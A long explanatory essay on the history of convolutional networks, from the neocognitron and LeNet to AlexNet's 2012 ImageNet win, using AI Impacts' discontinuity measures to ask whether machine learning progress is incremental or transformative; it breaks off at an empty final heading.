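# Incremental or Transformative: What the History of Convolutional Networks Says About the Next Decade of Machine Learning

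## What is a convolutional network, and what would make an advance incremental or transformative?

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides one small set of adjustable numbers across an image, so it can detect a pattern anywhere once it has learned to detect it in one place. By 1989, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were using such networks to read handwritten zip codes. In 2012 a far larger one won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2014 almost every team in that contest used convolutional networks.

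The history of convolutional networks matters to a disagreement about whether the next ten years of machine learning will bring steady small gains or breakthroughs that make new things possible. The networks look like a textbook breakthrough, but whether they were one depends partly on what they do and partly on what "transformative" means, which is harder to explain.

### Learning from labelled pictures

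Image classification means assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list. In the supervised version, people label a large collection of pictures, and a program then adjusts itself until its answers agree with the labels. The program receives each picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. In the usual format for grey images, the numbers run from 0 for black to 255 for white, as Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

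A neural network turns this grid into an answer through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (its weights), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The last layer has one unit per category, and the unit with the highest value gives the answer. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) used ten of these units, one per digit. For each training image, the target was +1 for the correct digit's unit and −1 for the other nine. Back-propagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the gap between the target and actual outputs. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows the gap, then repeats this over the whole collection. A network with enough weights can memorise its examples, so only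 its performance on unseen images counts. Le Cun and colleagues trained on 9,840 digits and tested on 2,707 others.

The simplest design is the multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. It receives a picture as one long list of numbers, with no information about which pixels were neighbours. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) point out in *Scaling MLPs* that scrambling the pixels of every picture in the same way would leave a multilayer perceptron with exactly the same problem as before. A person could no longer tell what the pictures showed.

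### How convolution works

Convolution builds the missing information about which pixels are near each other into the network. The network lays a filter of 5×5 weights over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the 25 products and passes the sum through the fixed curve. It then moves the filter along and repeats this with the same 25 weights until it has covered the image. The results form a new, usually smaller grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter. That pattern might be a vertical edge or the end of a pen stroke. Training sets the filter's weights, as it does all the others, so nobody has to design the pattern by hand.

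Each filter detects one kind of pattern, so a layer has several filters, each with its own map. The next layer slides its filters over those maps instead of the raw image, so it responds to combinations of patterns, such as edges that meet in a corner. Higher layers respond to larger combinations, such as the corners and strokes that make a 4. Between these layers, Le Cun and colleagues put others that average small blocks of each map and halve its resolution. They argued that a feature's exact position matters less in higher layers, and that a coarser map is less sensitive to a digit that sits slightly off centre.

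Their case for sharing the weights was that a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts too. It also saves a great many weights. The companion paper, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, describes a network whose first layer makes a convenient sum. The input is a 16×16 image, or 256 pixels. The layer has twelve feature maps of 8×8 units each, or 768 units, because the filters move two pixels at a time. If every unit had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need 768 × 256 = 196,608 weights. With one 5×5 filter per map it needs 12 × 25 = 300, the figure in *ConvNet*, an online summary of the design. (Both counts leave out the biases, constants that the network adds to the sums.)

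The saving comes from small patches and shared weights. Connecting each unit to only a 5×5 patch reduces the number of weights to 768 × 25 = 19,200, about a tenth. Making all 64 units of a map use the same 25 weights divides that by 64, to 300. Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic, however, because each unit still does its own 25 multiplications. The layer therefore has about 655 times fewer weights to learn than the fully connected version, but still needs about a tenth of the arithmetic for each image.

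For all that, a convolutional layer is a special case of the multilayer perceptron. The weights between two layers form a table, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Bachmann and colleagues show this for a tiny image of two rows and three columns and a 2×2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄. The filter fits in two positions, left and right, so there are two outputs:

| | Top left | Top middle | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |
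|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left position | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ | 0 |
| Right position | 0 | f₁ | f₂ | 0 | f₃ | f₄ |

A multilayer perceptron could put twelve unrelated numbers in this table. Convolution forces four of them to be zero and fills the other eight places with four numbers, each used twice. Suppose the filter is −1, 1 in both rows, and the image is dark (0) except for a bright right-hand column (1). The filter gives 0 at the left position and 2 at the right, where the edge is. In the zip-code network, the same table has 768 rows and 256 columns. Nearly all the entries are zero, and the rest repeat the same 300 numbers.

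Convolution restricts what a network can compute, and a large enough multilayer perceptron could in principle compute anything a convolutional network can. Assumptions of this kind, built into a method before it sees any data, are called inductive bias. Le Cun and colleagues thought a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many free weights to do well on new digits, which was a sensible worry with fewer than ten thousand examples. Whether the assumptions still help with millions of examples is a separate question. The vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them, makes weaker assumptions about images than a convolutional network does.

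### The contest and its yardsticks

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check what each one showed. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories, which from 2012 included 120 breeds of dog. The organisers withheld the labels of 100,000 test images. The older PASCAL VOC contest had 20 categories and about 20,000 images.

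At that scale, the organisers could provide only one label per photograph. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a system that answered "apple" would be marked wrong for naming something that was there. They therefore allowed each system five guesses. Top-5 error is the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the five. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The choice of measure seems not to have affected who won, since Russakovsky and colleagues found that counting only the first guess put the entries in the same order. It does affect how progress looks on a graph, because an error rate that is already below 10% cannot fall by another ten percentage points.

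Compute can mean computing resources of any kind, as it does in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), but for comparing methods it is more useful to define it as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's error and its compute, its size or the amount of data it learns from. It is usually a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always divides the error by a fixed factor. For example, if ten times the compute cuts the error from 16% to 8%, another tenfold increase cuts it to 4%. Scaling laws are patterns that researchers have found in their measurements, not mathematical necessities. Bachmann and colleagues found one even for the multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network.

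Scaling laws matter to the dispute about breakthroughs because they distinguish two ways to reduce error. Researchers can keep the same method and spend more, which moves them along the curve, or find a better method, which moves them to a lower or steeper curve. Outsiders can find the two hard to tell apart, especially when a new method and a much larger budget arrive in the same year.

### What "transformative" can mean

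An advance may be transformative because it jumps above the previous trend. AI Impacts (2019), a group that studies the history of technological progress, calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it in years. It calculates how many years the advance would have taken at the average past rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. If a record had been improving by two points a year and then improved by twelve in a single year, the twelve points would be worth six years, and the discontinuity would be five years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as substantial from ten years and as large from a hundred. On this reading, an advance that lands on the trend is incremental, however steep the trend is. A field that stalls for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once also has no discontinuity.

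The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on which trend one chooses. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years early if one expects ship sizes to grow linearly or exponentially. But the warships Grace used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that curve reduces the figure to between 11 and 13 years.

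People also call an advance transformative when it makes possible a task that was impossible before, and incremental when it lets people do better, or more cheaply, something they could already do. Whether a task counts as possible depends on what the user needs. Le Cun and colleagues noted that someone running a real digit reader cares less about its raw error rate than about how many digits it must reject to keep mistakes down to 1%. Their network had to reject 9% of handwritten digits. The same network could therefore make automatic sorting possible at a post office with clerks to spare but not at one without.

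The remaining sense concerns the effect on the economy and society, and definitions differ widely in how large that effect must be. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reserved "transformative AI" for systems that bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later complained mildly that most people who encountered this definition took it to mean something much smaller. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) applies the term to software that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. That describes an ability, which affects society only if people use the machines. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The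 Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish several levels of social change rather than setting a single threshold. Their approach suits convolutional networks better, because a method can have large effects without causing an industrial revolution. An advance is incremental in this sense if work and daily life go on much as before, even if it set new benchmark records.

The history of crossing the Atlantic shows that an advance can be transformative in one of these senses but not in another. The *Great Eastern* was an enormous jump in size but a commercial failure. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years and then sold it, after which it laid telegraph cable. The range of aircraft grew in stages, from a few hundred feet in 1903 to the 1,600 or so miles needed for a non-stop crossing, which became possible in 1919. That flight may have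 been an ordinary step on a graph of aircraft range, but on a graph of the fastest Atlantic crossing it is a huge discontinuity, at about four times the speed of the best liners.

An advance can greatly affect people's lives without causing a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found that when penicillin arrived, American syphilis deaths did not suddenly fall by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

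A prediction that the next decade of machine learning will be "incremental" is therefore three predictions, and one could easily prove right while another proves wrong. Sarma and colleagues see the same problem in forecasts of human-level AI, where much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing technical capability, practical deployment and social transformation. Clearer terms would not remove all disagreement, because they also report that people with similar training who use the same data and definitions still reach very different conclusions.

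### What one case can show

That leaves room for evidence, and there is an unusual amount of it for convolutional networks. The early papers give the layer sizes, the number of weights and the error rates, though not always every detail of the wiring. The ImageNet contest gave rival methods the same test each year and published the scores. Researchers can still train the old networks alongside the alternatives, whereas no one can run a similar comparison for the *Great Eastern*. So we can investigate how long the method took to mature, how far its results exceeded the trend, how much of the gain came from convolution itself, and who predicted it.

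It is still only one case, and people study it because it was spectacular. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere makes this point about the *Great Eastern*, a ship that came to his attention because it was surprising and is therefore weak evidence of how often such things happen. Larger collections can have the same bias. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found substantial discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but the group had looked for abrupt changes and warns that its sample leans heavily towards them, so the result doesn't show that half of all technologies advance abruptly.

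The history of convolutional networks can show in detail how one breakthrough came about, and it can refute sweeping claims, such as the claim that an important method always proves its worth within a few years. It can't show how often promising methods become breakthroughs, because that would require counting all the methods that looked promising in 1989, including those now forgotten.

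## How did convolutional networks get from the 1980s to the 2012 breakthrough?

The first convolutional network, had no good way to learn, but most of the design that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 existed by 1989. By 1996, American banks were using a version of it to read cheques. Success with photographs took longer, mainly because computers were too slow and collections of labelled pictures were too small.

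### A network without a teacher

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that could recognise a pattern wherever it appeared in an image. Kunihiko Fukushima worked at the laboratories of NHK, the Japanese broadcaster, and wanted a model of how the brain recognises shapes. He also wanted to use it to read characters. Existing machines did this faster than people but far less accurately, and most needed each character in exactly the right position.

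Fukushima based the neocognitron's structure on the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat visual system. They found simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, and complex cells, which tolerate small shifts in the edge's position. The neocognitron alternates layers of artificial versions, called S-cells and C-cells. All the S-cells in one plane share the same set of input weights, applied at different positions, which is effectively convolution. A C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in a small patch does, so it keeps responding when the pattern moves slightly. Cells in later layers cover increasingly large parts of the image, until a single C-cell at the top covers all of it.

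The weak point of Fukushima's neocognitron was how it learned. Each time he presented a pattern, the program picked out the S-cells with the strongest responses, strengthened the connections that had made them respond, and copied the change to the other cells in their plane. Training used no labels. With enough repetition, each pattern came to activate its own cell in the last layer. But this rule only reinforces existing responses. If the network confuses two digits because an early layer misses a small stroke, the rule does not make that layer more sensitive to the stroke. Back-propagation can correct such a mistake, but it became popular only in the mid-1980s.

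### From zip codes to cheques

Researchers at Bell Laboratories moved towards learned filters in steps. Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, combined a neural network with classical techniques and chose the weights of the early layers by hand. A year later, Le Cun and colleagues used training to set every weight.

LeCun and colleagues trained their zip-code network, which had 9,760 weights and biases, on 7,291 handwritten digits from American mail. Training took 23 passes through the digits and three days on a Sun workstation, compared with about 90 seconds when it was repeated on a laptop in 2022. The original network misclassified 5.0% of 2,007 digits it had not been trained on.

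A larger network would have done better, but it was impractical in 1989. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describe LeNet-5, a successor with about 60,000 weights. They explain that in 1989 a network that complex would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had, so they didn't consider it. By 1998 they had the MNIST collection of 60,000 training digits and a processor that could train LeNet-5 in two to three days. The network misread 0.95% of the test digits. When they added 540,000 randomly stretched, shifted and slanted copies of the training images, the error fell to 0.8%.

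That was an excellent result, but support vector machines came close. A support vector machine is a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between categories. In its plain form it has no more built-in information about images than a multilayer perceptron, yet it misclassified just 1.1% to 1.4% of the digits, and a modified version matched LeNet-5's 0.8%. Multilayer perceptrons did worse. Their lowest error rates were 2.45% on the ordinary images and 1.6% on images straightened beforehand. The best result in the comparison, 0.7%, came from combining three smaller convolutional networks.

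In 1998, accuracy alone gave little reason to expect one of these methods to dominate. Convolutional networks had a clearer lead in computational efficiency. A plain support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit. A slimmed-down version needed 650,000, which was still about 60% more than LeNet-5.

Convolutional networks were already useful outside the laboratory in the 1990s, as a cheque reader built around LeNet-5 showed. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it read at least half of all cheques with an error rate below 1% and left the rest to clerks. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had rejected 31% at the same error rate. The manufacturer NCR put the system into its machines, and several American banks used it from June 1996. LeCun and colleagues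 report in some passages that it read millions of cheques per day, and in another that it read millions per month.

Well before 2012, convolutional networks had helped make it economical to read cheques by machine, which it hadn't been before. The system also had to find the amount on the cheque, cut it into characters and check the result against the rules for writing amounts. LeCun and colleagues credit the improvement partly to a bigger network with more training data and partly to better design of the rest of the system.

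### Why most vision researchers designed features by hand

The usual way to recognise objects in the 1990s and 2000s had two stages. Researchers first wrote a program that reduced each image to a list of features, such as counts of the edges running in each direction within a small patch. They then trained a fairly simple classifier on these lists. According to LeCun and colleagues, this split dated from a time when classifiers could handle only short lists of numbers and easily separable categories. They complained that accuracy depended on the designer's ability to choose good features, and that the features had to be redesigned for each new problem.

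They were right about the drawback, but the alternative was hardly available for photographs, which are harder to classify than digits. Digits are small, grey and neatly centred, and there are only ten of them. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper on the winning network, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton note that convolutional networks had required too much computation to apply at large scale to high-resolution images. Until shortly before then, most collections of labelled pictures had only tens of thousands of images, too few to train a large network without it memorising many of them. Many researchers also believed that networks with many layers were hard to train.

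As an undergraduate in 1990, Jeff Dean, later a Google engineer, was convinced that neural networks needed only more computing power, and he wrote a thesis on training them with 64 processors instead of one. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, he estimates that they actually needed about a million times as much computing power. He was right, but some twenty years too early, and anyone who had acted on his idea in 1990 would have had little to show for it. Hand-designed features gave better results on photographs with the computers and data of the day, so it was reasonable to prefer them.

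### Graphics processors, contest wins and ImageNet

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that draws images for video games by doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. A layer of a neural network also consists of many multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. According to Dean, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly 20 times faster on a GPU in 2004, and Rajat Raina and colleagues reported speedups of up to 72.6 times in 2008 for some methods that learn without labels. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, recounts how two graduate students used GPUs in 2009 to train a speech recogniser that slightly beat the best earlier results on a standard test.

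Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021) cites a fourfold speedup from running shallow convolutional networks on GPUs in 2006, and a sixtyfold speedup for deep ones in 2011. These figures don't form a trend, because each compares a particular GPU program with a particular CPU program. They do show that GPUs were useful for neural networks years before the ImageNet contest made the hardware famous.

The sixtyfold speedup came from Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. Their network won a contest in reading Chinese handwriting in May 2011 and another in recognising traffic signs that August. It misidentified 0.56% of the signs, against an average of 1.16% for people who took the same test. By Schmidhuber's count, it had won four contests in a row by September 2012. The group also reduced the error on MNIST, the test earlier used for LeNet-5, to below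 0.3%.

ImageNet then supplied a much larger and more varied problem. The full collection had over 15 million labelled images in about 22,000 categories, from which the contest took its 1.2 million training images. The change in scale is easiest to see next to the earlier networks:

| | Zip-code network (1989) | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
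| Numbers per input image | 256 | 1,024 | 150,528 |
| Weights | 9,760 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training time | 3 days | 2–3 days | 5–6 days |
| Hardware | One workstation | One 200 MHz processor | Two gaming GPUs |

The winning network is usually called AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. The training times in the table are nearly the same, although the networks differ in size by a factor of thousands. Researchers seem to have built whatever they could train in about a week. Krizhevsky and colleagues confirm that GPU memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the size of their network.

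By a rough calculation, the processor that trained LeNet-5 in 1998 would have needed about a thousand years to train AlexNet at the same pace. Compute grows with the number of connections in a network and the number of times it processes a training image. LeNet-5 had 345,308 connections and went through its 60,000 digits 20 times, or 1.2 million presentations. AlexNet had about 630 million connections, according to slides by Krizhevsky and colleagues, and went through its images about 90 times, or 108 million presentations. That is roughly 160,000 times as much arithmetic. More efficient code would have shortened the training, but not enough to make it practical without faster hardware.

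### AlexNet, part by part

AlexNet takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The filter sizes in the paper are enough to work out where the weights are (biases aside):

| Layer | Filters or units | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters of 11×11×3 | 35,000 |
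| 2, convolutional | 256 filters of 5×5×48 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters of 3×3×256 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters of 3×3×192 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 filters of 3×3×192 | 442,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 4.1 million |

The third number in each filter size is the number of colour channels or feature maps the filter covers. After the first, second and fifth layers, the network shrinks its maps by keeping only the highest value in each small block, an operation called max-pooling. LeNet-5 took averages instead.

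Most of AlexNet's weights are in its fully connected layers, which form a multilayer perceptron. The five convolutional layers contain about 2.3 million weights, less than 4% of the total, but they account for about 90% of the arithmetic because the network applies each filter across the whole image. They also matter for accuracy. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers, the top-1 error (the share of images for which the first guess is wrong) rose by about two percentage points.

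AlexNet's units use a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped curves such as tanh. These flatten out for large inputs, so changing the weights barely alters the output, and back-propagation makes only small updates. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, a four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh. The speedup varies between networks, but if it were the same for AlexNet, training with tanh would have taken about a month instead of less than a week.

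Krizhevsky and colleagues used GTX 580 GPUs, which had only 3 gigabytes of memory each, too little for the whole network. They put half of the filters on each of two GPUs and let the GPUs exchange results only at certain layers, so the filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 take input from only half of the feature maps in the previous layer.

With 60 million weights and 1.2 million images, the network could easily have memorised its examples. To reduce this risk, Krizhevsky and colleagues shrank each picture to 256×256 pixels and trained on random 224×224 pieces of it and their mirror images, which multiplied the number of possible training images by 2,048. They also varied the colour and brightness, since an object stays the same when the lighting changes. Finally, they used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers each time the network processed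 a training image, so that no unit's output could depend on particular other units being active. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. At test time all the units were active, with their outputs halved to compensate.

The paper reports what some of these choices were worth, in percentage points of error:

| Choice | Top-1 error falls by | Top-5 error falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs and more filters, instead of one GPU | 1.7 | 1.2 |
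| Damping units when neighbouring maps are very active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Letting the pooling blocks overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging the answers for ten pieces of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Varying colour and brightness in training | over 1 | not given |

None of the improvements in the table comes close to explaining AlexNet's lead over earlier methods. On the 2010 contest's test images, which the team used for most of its experiments, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best previously published result. The improvements in the table may not be additive, and the one for two GPUs is probably too low, because the smaller network in that comparison kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size. Dropout and the random pieces may well have mattered more, but the paper gives no figures for them and reports only that the network overfitted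 substantially without them. The team also didn't train a version without convolution, so its experiments can't show how much convolution contributed to the result.

### Why there are two winning scores

Accounts of the 2012 contest give AlexNet's top-5 error as either 16.4% or 15.3%. Both figures are correct for the contest's test images, but they come from different combinations of networks.

A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced this to 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five similar networks. They then added two more networks, which they had trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images before adjusting them to the contest's categories. Averaging all seven reduced the error to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

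The 16.4% figure is better for comparing methods because it comes from training only on the contest's own images. The comparison is fair even with averaging, since the runner-up also averaged several classifiers, built on hand-designed features. The extra data contributed only 1.1 points of the 10.9-point winning margin, and even a single AlexNet would have won by 8 points. The advantage also held on an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, where a slightly deeper AlexNet had a top-5 error of 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published method.

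### Old ingredients, new ingredients and the credit for them

By 1998, researchers already used filters with shared weights, back-propagation and distorted copies of training images, and they combined several networks. Schmidhuber traces max-pooling to work on speech in 1990 and on images in 1993. ReLUs were also old. Fukushima's S-cells output zero whenever their total input was negative, and Schmidhuber dates the idea to a 1969 paper by Fukushima. But researchers discovered only shortly before AlexNet that ReLUs made deep networks easy to train with back-propagation alone, which Bengio and colleagues call an unexpected surprise.

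The name "dropout" was new in 2012, though Schmidhuber considers the method a variant of one that Stephen Hanson published in 1990. Overlapping pooling and the damping of units were small novelties with small effects. The large changes since 1998 were GPUs, programs that used them well, and ImageNet.

The newer techniques mattered because they solved problems that arise mainly in large networks. LeNet-5's error on new digits did not rise as training went on, so dropout would have had little overfitting to reduce in 1998, and a sixfold speedup matters less when training takes two days. Someone testing these techniques on the networks of the time could easily have dismissed them.

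The dispute over credit is partly about which of these ingredients was decisive. Bengio and colleagues give the usual account in their Turing Award lecture, crediting AlexNet's victory to the labelled images collected by Fei-Fei Li's team and to Krizhevsky's efficient use of GPUs. They describe AlexNet as basically the kind of network that LeCun's group had been developing for years. Their account of the contest leaves out Cireșan. Schmidhuber objects that Cireșan's similar network had already won four contests, that the basic architecture was Fukushima's, and that the only important task left by then was to make known methods run fast on GPUs.

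Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. Schmidhuber (2022) acknowledges in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that featuring his own team's work so prominently seems to imply a conflict of interest, and two of the three Turing lecturers are also writing about their own contributions. Schmidhuber has a good case on priority, since Krizhevsky and colleagues called their two-GPU design somewhat similar to Cireșan's. But ImageNet was a much broader test than traffic signs or handwriting, and it was the result there that persuaded most vision researchers.

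Separate groups in Switzerland and Canada had similar successes within about a year and a half, which matters more for forecasting than who was first. This suggests that fast hardware and large datasets had made the breakthrough likely, and that it would probably have come soon without AlexNet.

### The switch after 2012

Other researchers found it unusually easy to switch to convolutional networks because Krizhevsky and colleagues published their GPU code, and the chips were ordinary consumer products. Free software such as Caffe and Torch soon let people build and alter these networks without writing GPU programs. Within two years, other groups had adapted the network to find and outline objects in images, though some vision researchers had at first doubted that its success would carry over to other tasks.

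Bengio and colleagues recall that the field rapidly abandoned its hand-designed methods, and the contest's records support their account. Russakovsky and colleagues report that most entries already used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014.

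## Did the 2012 result break the trend?

By AI Impacts' measure, AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the trend in the ImageNet contest, less than the ten years the group requires for a substantial discontinuity. But that trend consisted of just two earlier results. The winning error rate also fell about four times as fast, in proportional terms, after 2012 as before, which mattered more in the end than the 2012 jump.

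### The winning errors

The winning top-5 errors up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for 2015, 2016 and 2017 come from ImageNet's results for each year. All are for systems trained only on the contest's own images. The other columns are calculated from the unrounded errors.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error | Images per mistake |
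|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% | 15.0 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% | 28.0 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% | 33.4 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 25% | 44.4 |

The error rate fell by far more percentage points in 2012 than in any other year, but it fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015. The number of images classified per mistake rose more in every later year than it did in 2012.

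Luck in the choice of test images can't explain AlexNet's lead. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images thousands of times and recalculated the scores. In 99.9% of cases AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, while the runner-up's range started at 25.7%.

### Three, four or six years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses only the errors for 2010, 2011 and 2012. The error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, which counts as one year of progress. It fell by another 9.4 points by 2012, or 3.9 years of progress at that rate. Since only one year had passed, the discontinuity is 2.9 years.

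The same steps work on other scales:

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years' worth of progress | Minus the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of the error (images per mistake) | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

On the logarithmic scale, equal steps represent equal percentage cuts in the error rate. The 2011 winner made 8.5% fewer mistakes than the 2010 winner, and AlexNet made 36% fewer than the 2011 winner. At 8.5% a year, a 36% cut would take 5.1 years. On the reciprocal scale, which measures images per mistake, the same drop in error counts for more when the error rate is already low. Going from 4% to 2% adds 25 images per mistake, while going from 28% to 26% adds about a quarter of an image.

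AI Impacts considers the raw error the least plausible of the three scales, since cutting error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. A straight line through the first two winning errors would also reach zero before 2022. Another reason to prefer the logarithm is that if error follows a power law in compute, and the compute people use grows by a constant factor each year, then error should shrink by a constant proportion each year. That reasoning makes four years the best of the three answers, though nobody had measured such a law for the hand-designed systems that won in 2010 and 2011.

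### A trend made of two points

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts tests a result for a discontinuity only if there are at least two earlier results. AlexNet has exactly two, and curves of many shapes can pass through two points, so the group calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

The 2010 and 2011 results are also weaker evidence of a trend than they look. Eleven teams took part in 2010 but only four in 2011, and NEC, the 2010 winner, did not return. Xerox's research centre won in 2011 with 25.8% error, after scoring 33.6% the year before. Adding or removing one strong entry in either year could have changed the trend.

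The contest also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, partly to remove ones like "New Zealand beach" that made no sense once systems also had to locate objects. In 2012 they replaced another 90 categories with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the number of categories and images hardly changed. Still, a team that included Xerox had an error of 27.1% in 2012, slightly higher than Xerox's winning error in 2011, which may mean that the dog breeds made the test harder. If so, AlexNet's improvement was a little larger than it looks.

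A small change in the inputs can change whether AlexNet counts as a substantial discontinuity. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 27.2% instead of 28.2%, the discontinuity on the reciprocal scale would be 10.1 years, and AI Impacts would have had to list AlexNet as a substantial one. A century-long discontinuity would require a much larger change, with earlier progress on the raw scale of less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

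AlexNet can also be compared with its rivals instead of the previous record. The best hand-designed system of 2012 had an error of 26.2%, so hand-designed systems had improved by one percentage point a year since 2010. At that pace, they would have needed about ten more years to match AlexNet. The same calculation gives 13 years on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal. These figures aren't comparable with AI Impacts' threshold, because they measure the gap between two methods at one moment. They help explain why vision researchers who had spent years on hand-designed features found the result so shocking, even though it was only a few years ahead of the trend in records.

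### From a jump to a faster pace

From 2012 to 2017 the winning error rate fell by an average of 33% a year, compared with 9% between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet's 36% drop was typical of the years that followed, so in hindsight it looks like the start of a faster trend.

The growing gap between the contest's results and its old trend shows how much this matters. Suppose progress had continued at the 2010–2011 rate. The table shows how many years ahead of that schedule the winners were:

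| Scale | Lead in 2012 | Lead in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 3 years | 4 years |
| Logarithm | 4 years | 21 years |
| Reciprocal | 6 years | 117 years |

Using a logarithmic scale instead of the raw one doubles the answer for 2012 and multiplies it by about thirty for 2017. The raw figure barely grows after 2012 because an error of 16% can fall by at most 16 points. On the logarithmic scale, the faster pace after 2012 contributed about four times as much as the jump that year. A forecast that treated AlexNet as only "four years early" and assumed the old rate would resume would have been badly wrong within three years.

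AI Impacts' other case studies suggest that this is common. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the group's trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the superconductor discoveries of 1986 and 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. If it holds, a jump is worth noticing mainly as a sign that more fast progress may follow.

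The method may not have caused all of the faster progress, because success also attracts more people. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the contest received 29 entries in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016. Some of the faster progress must come from this extra effort, though it makes little difference to a forecaster whether a breakthrough speeds up progress directly or by attracting more people.

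### Other tests, other dates

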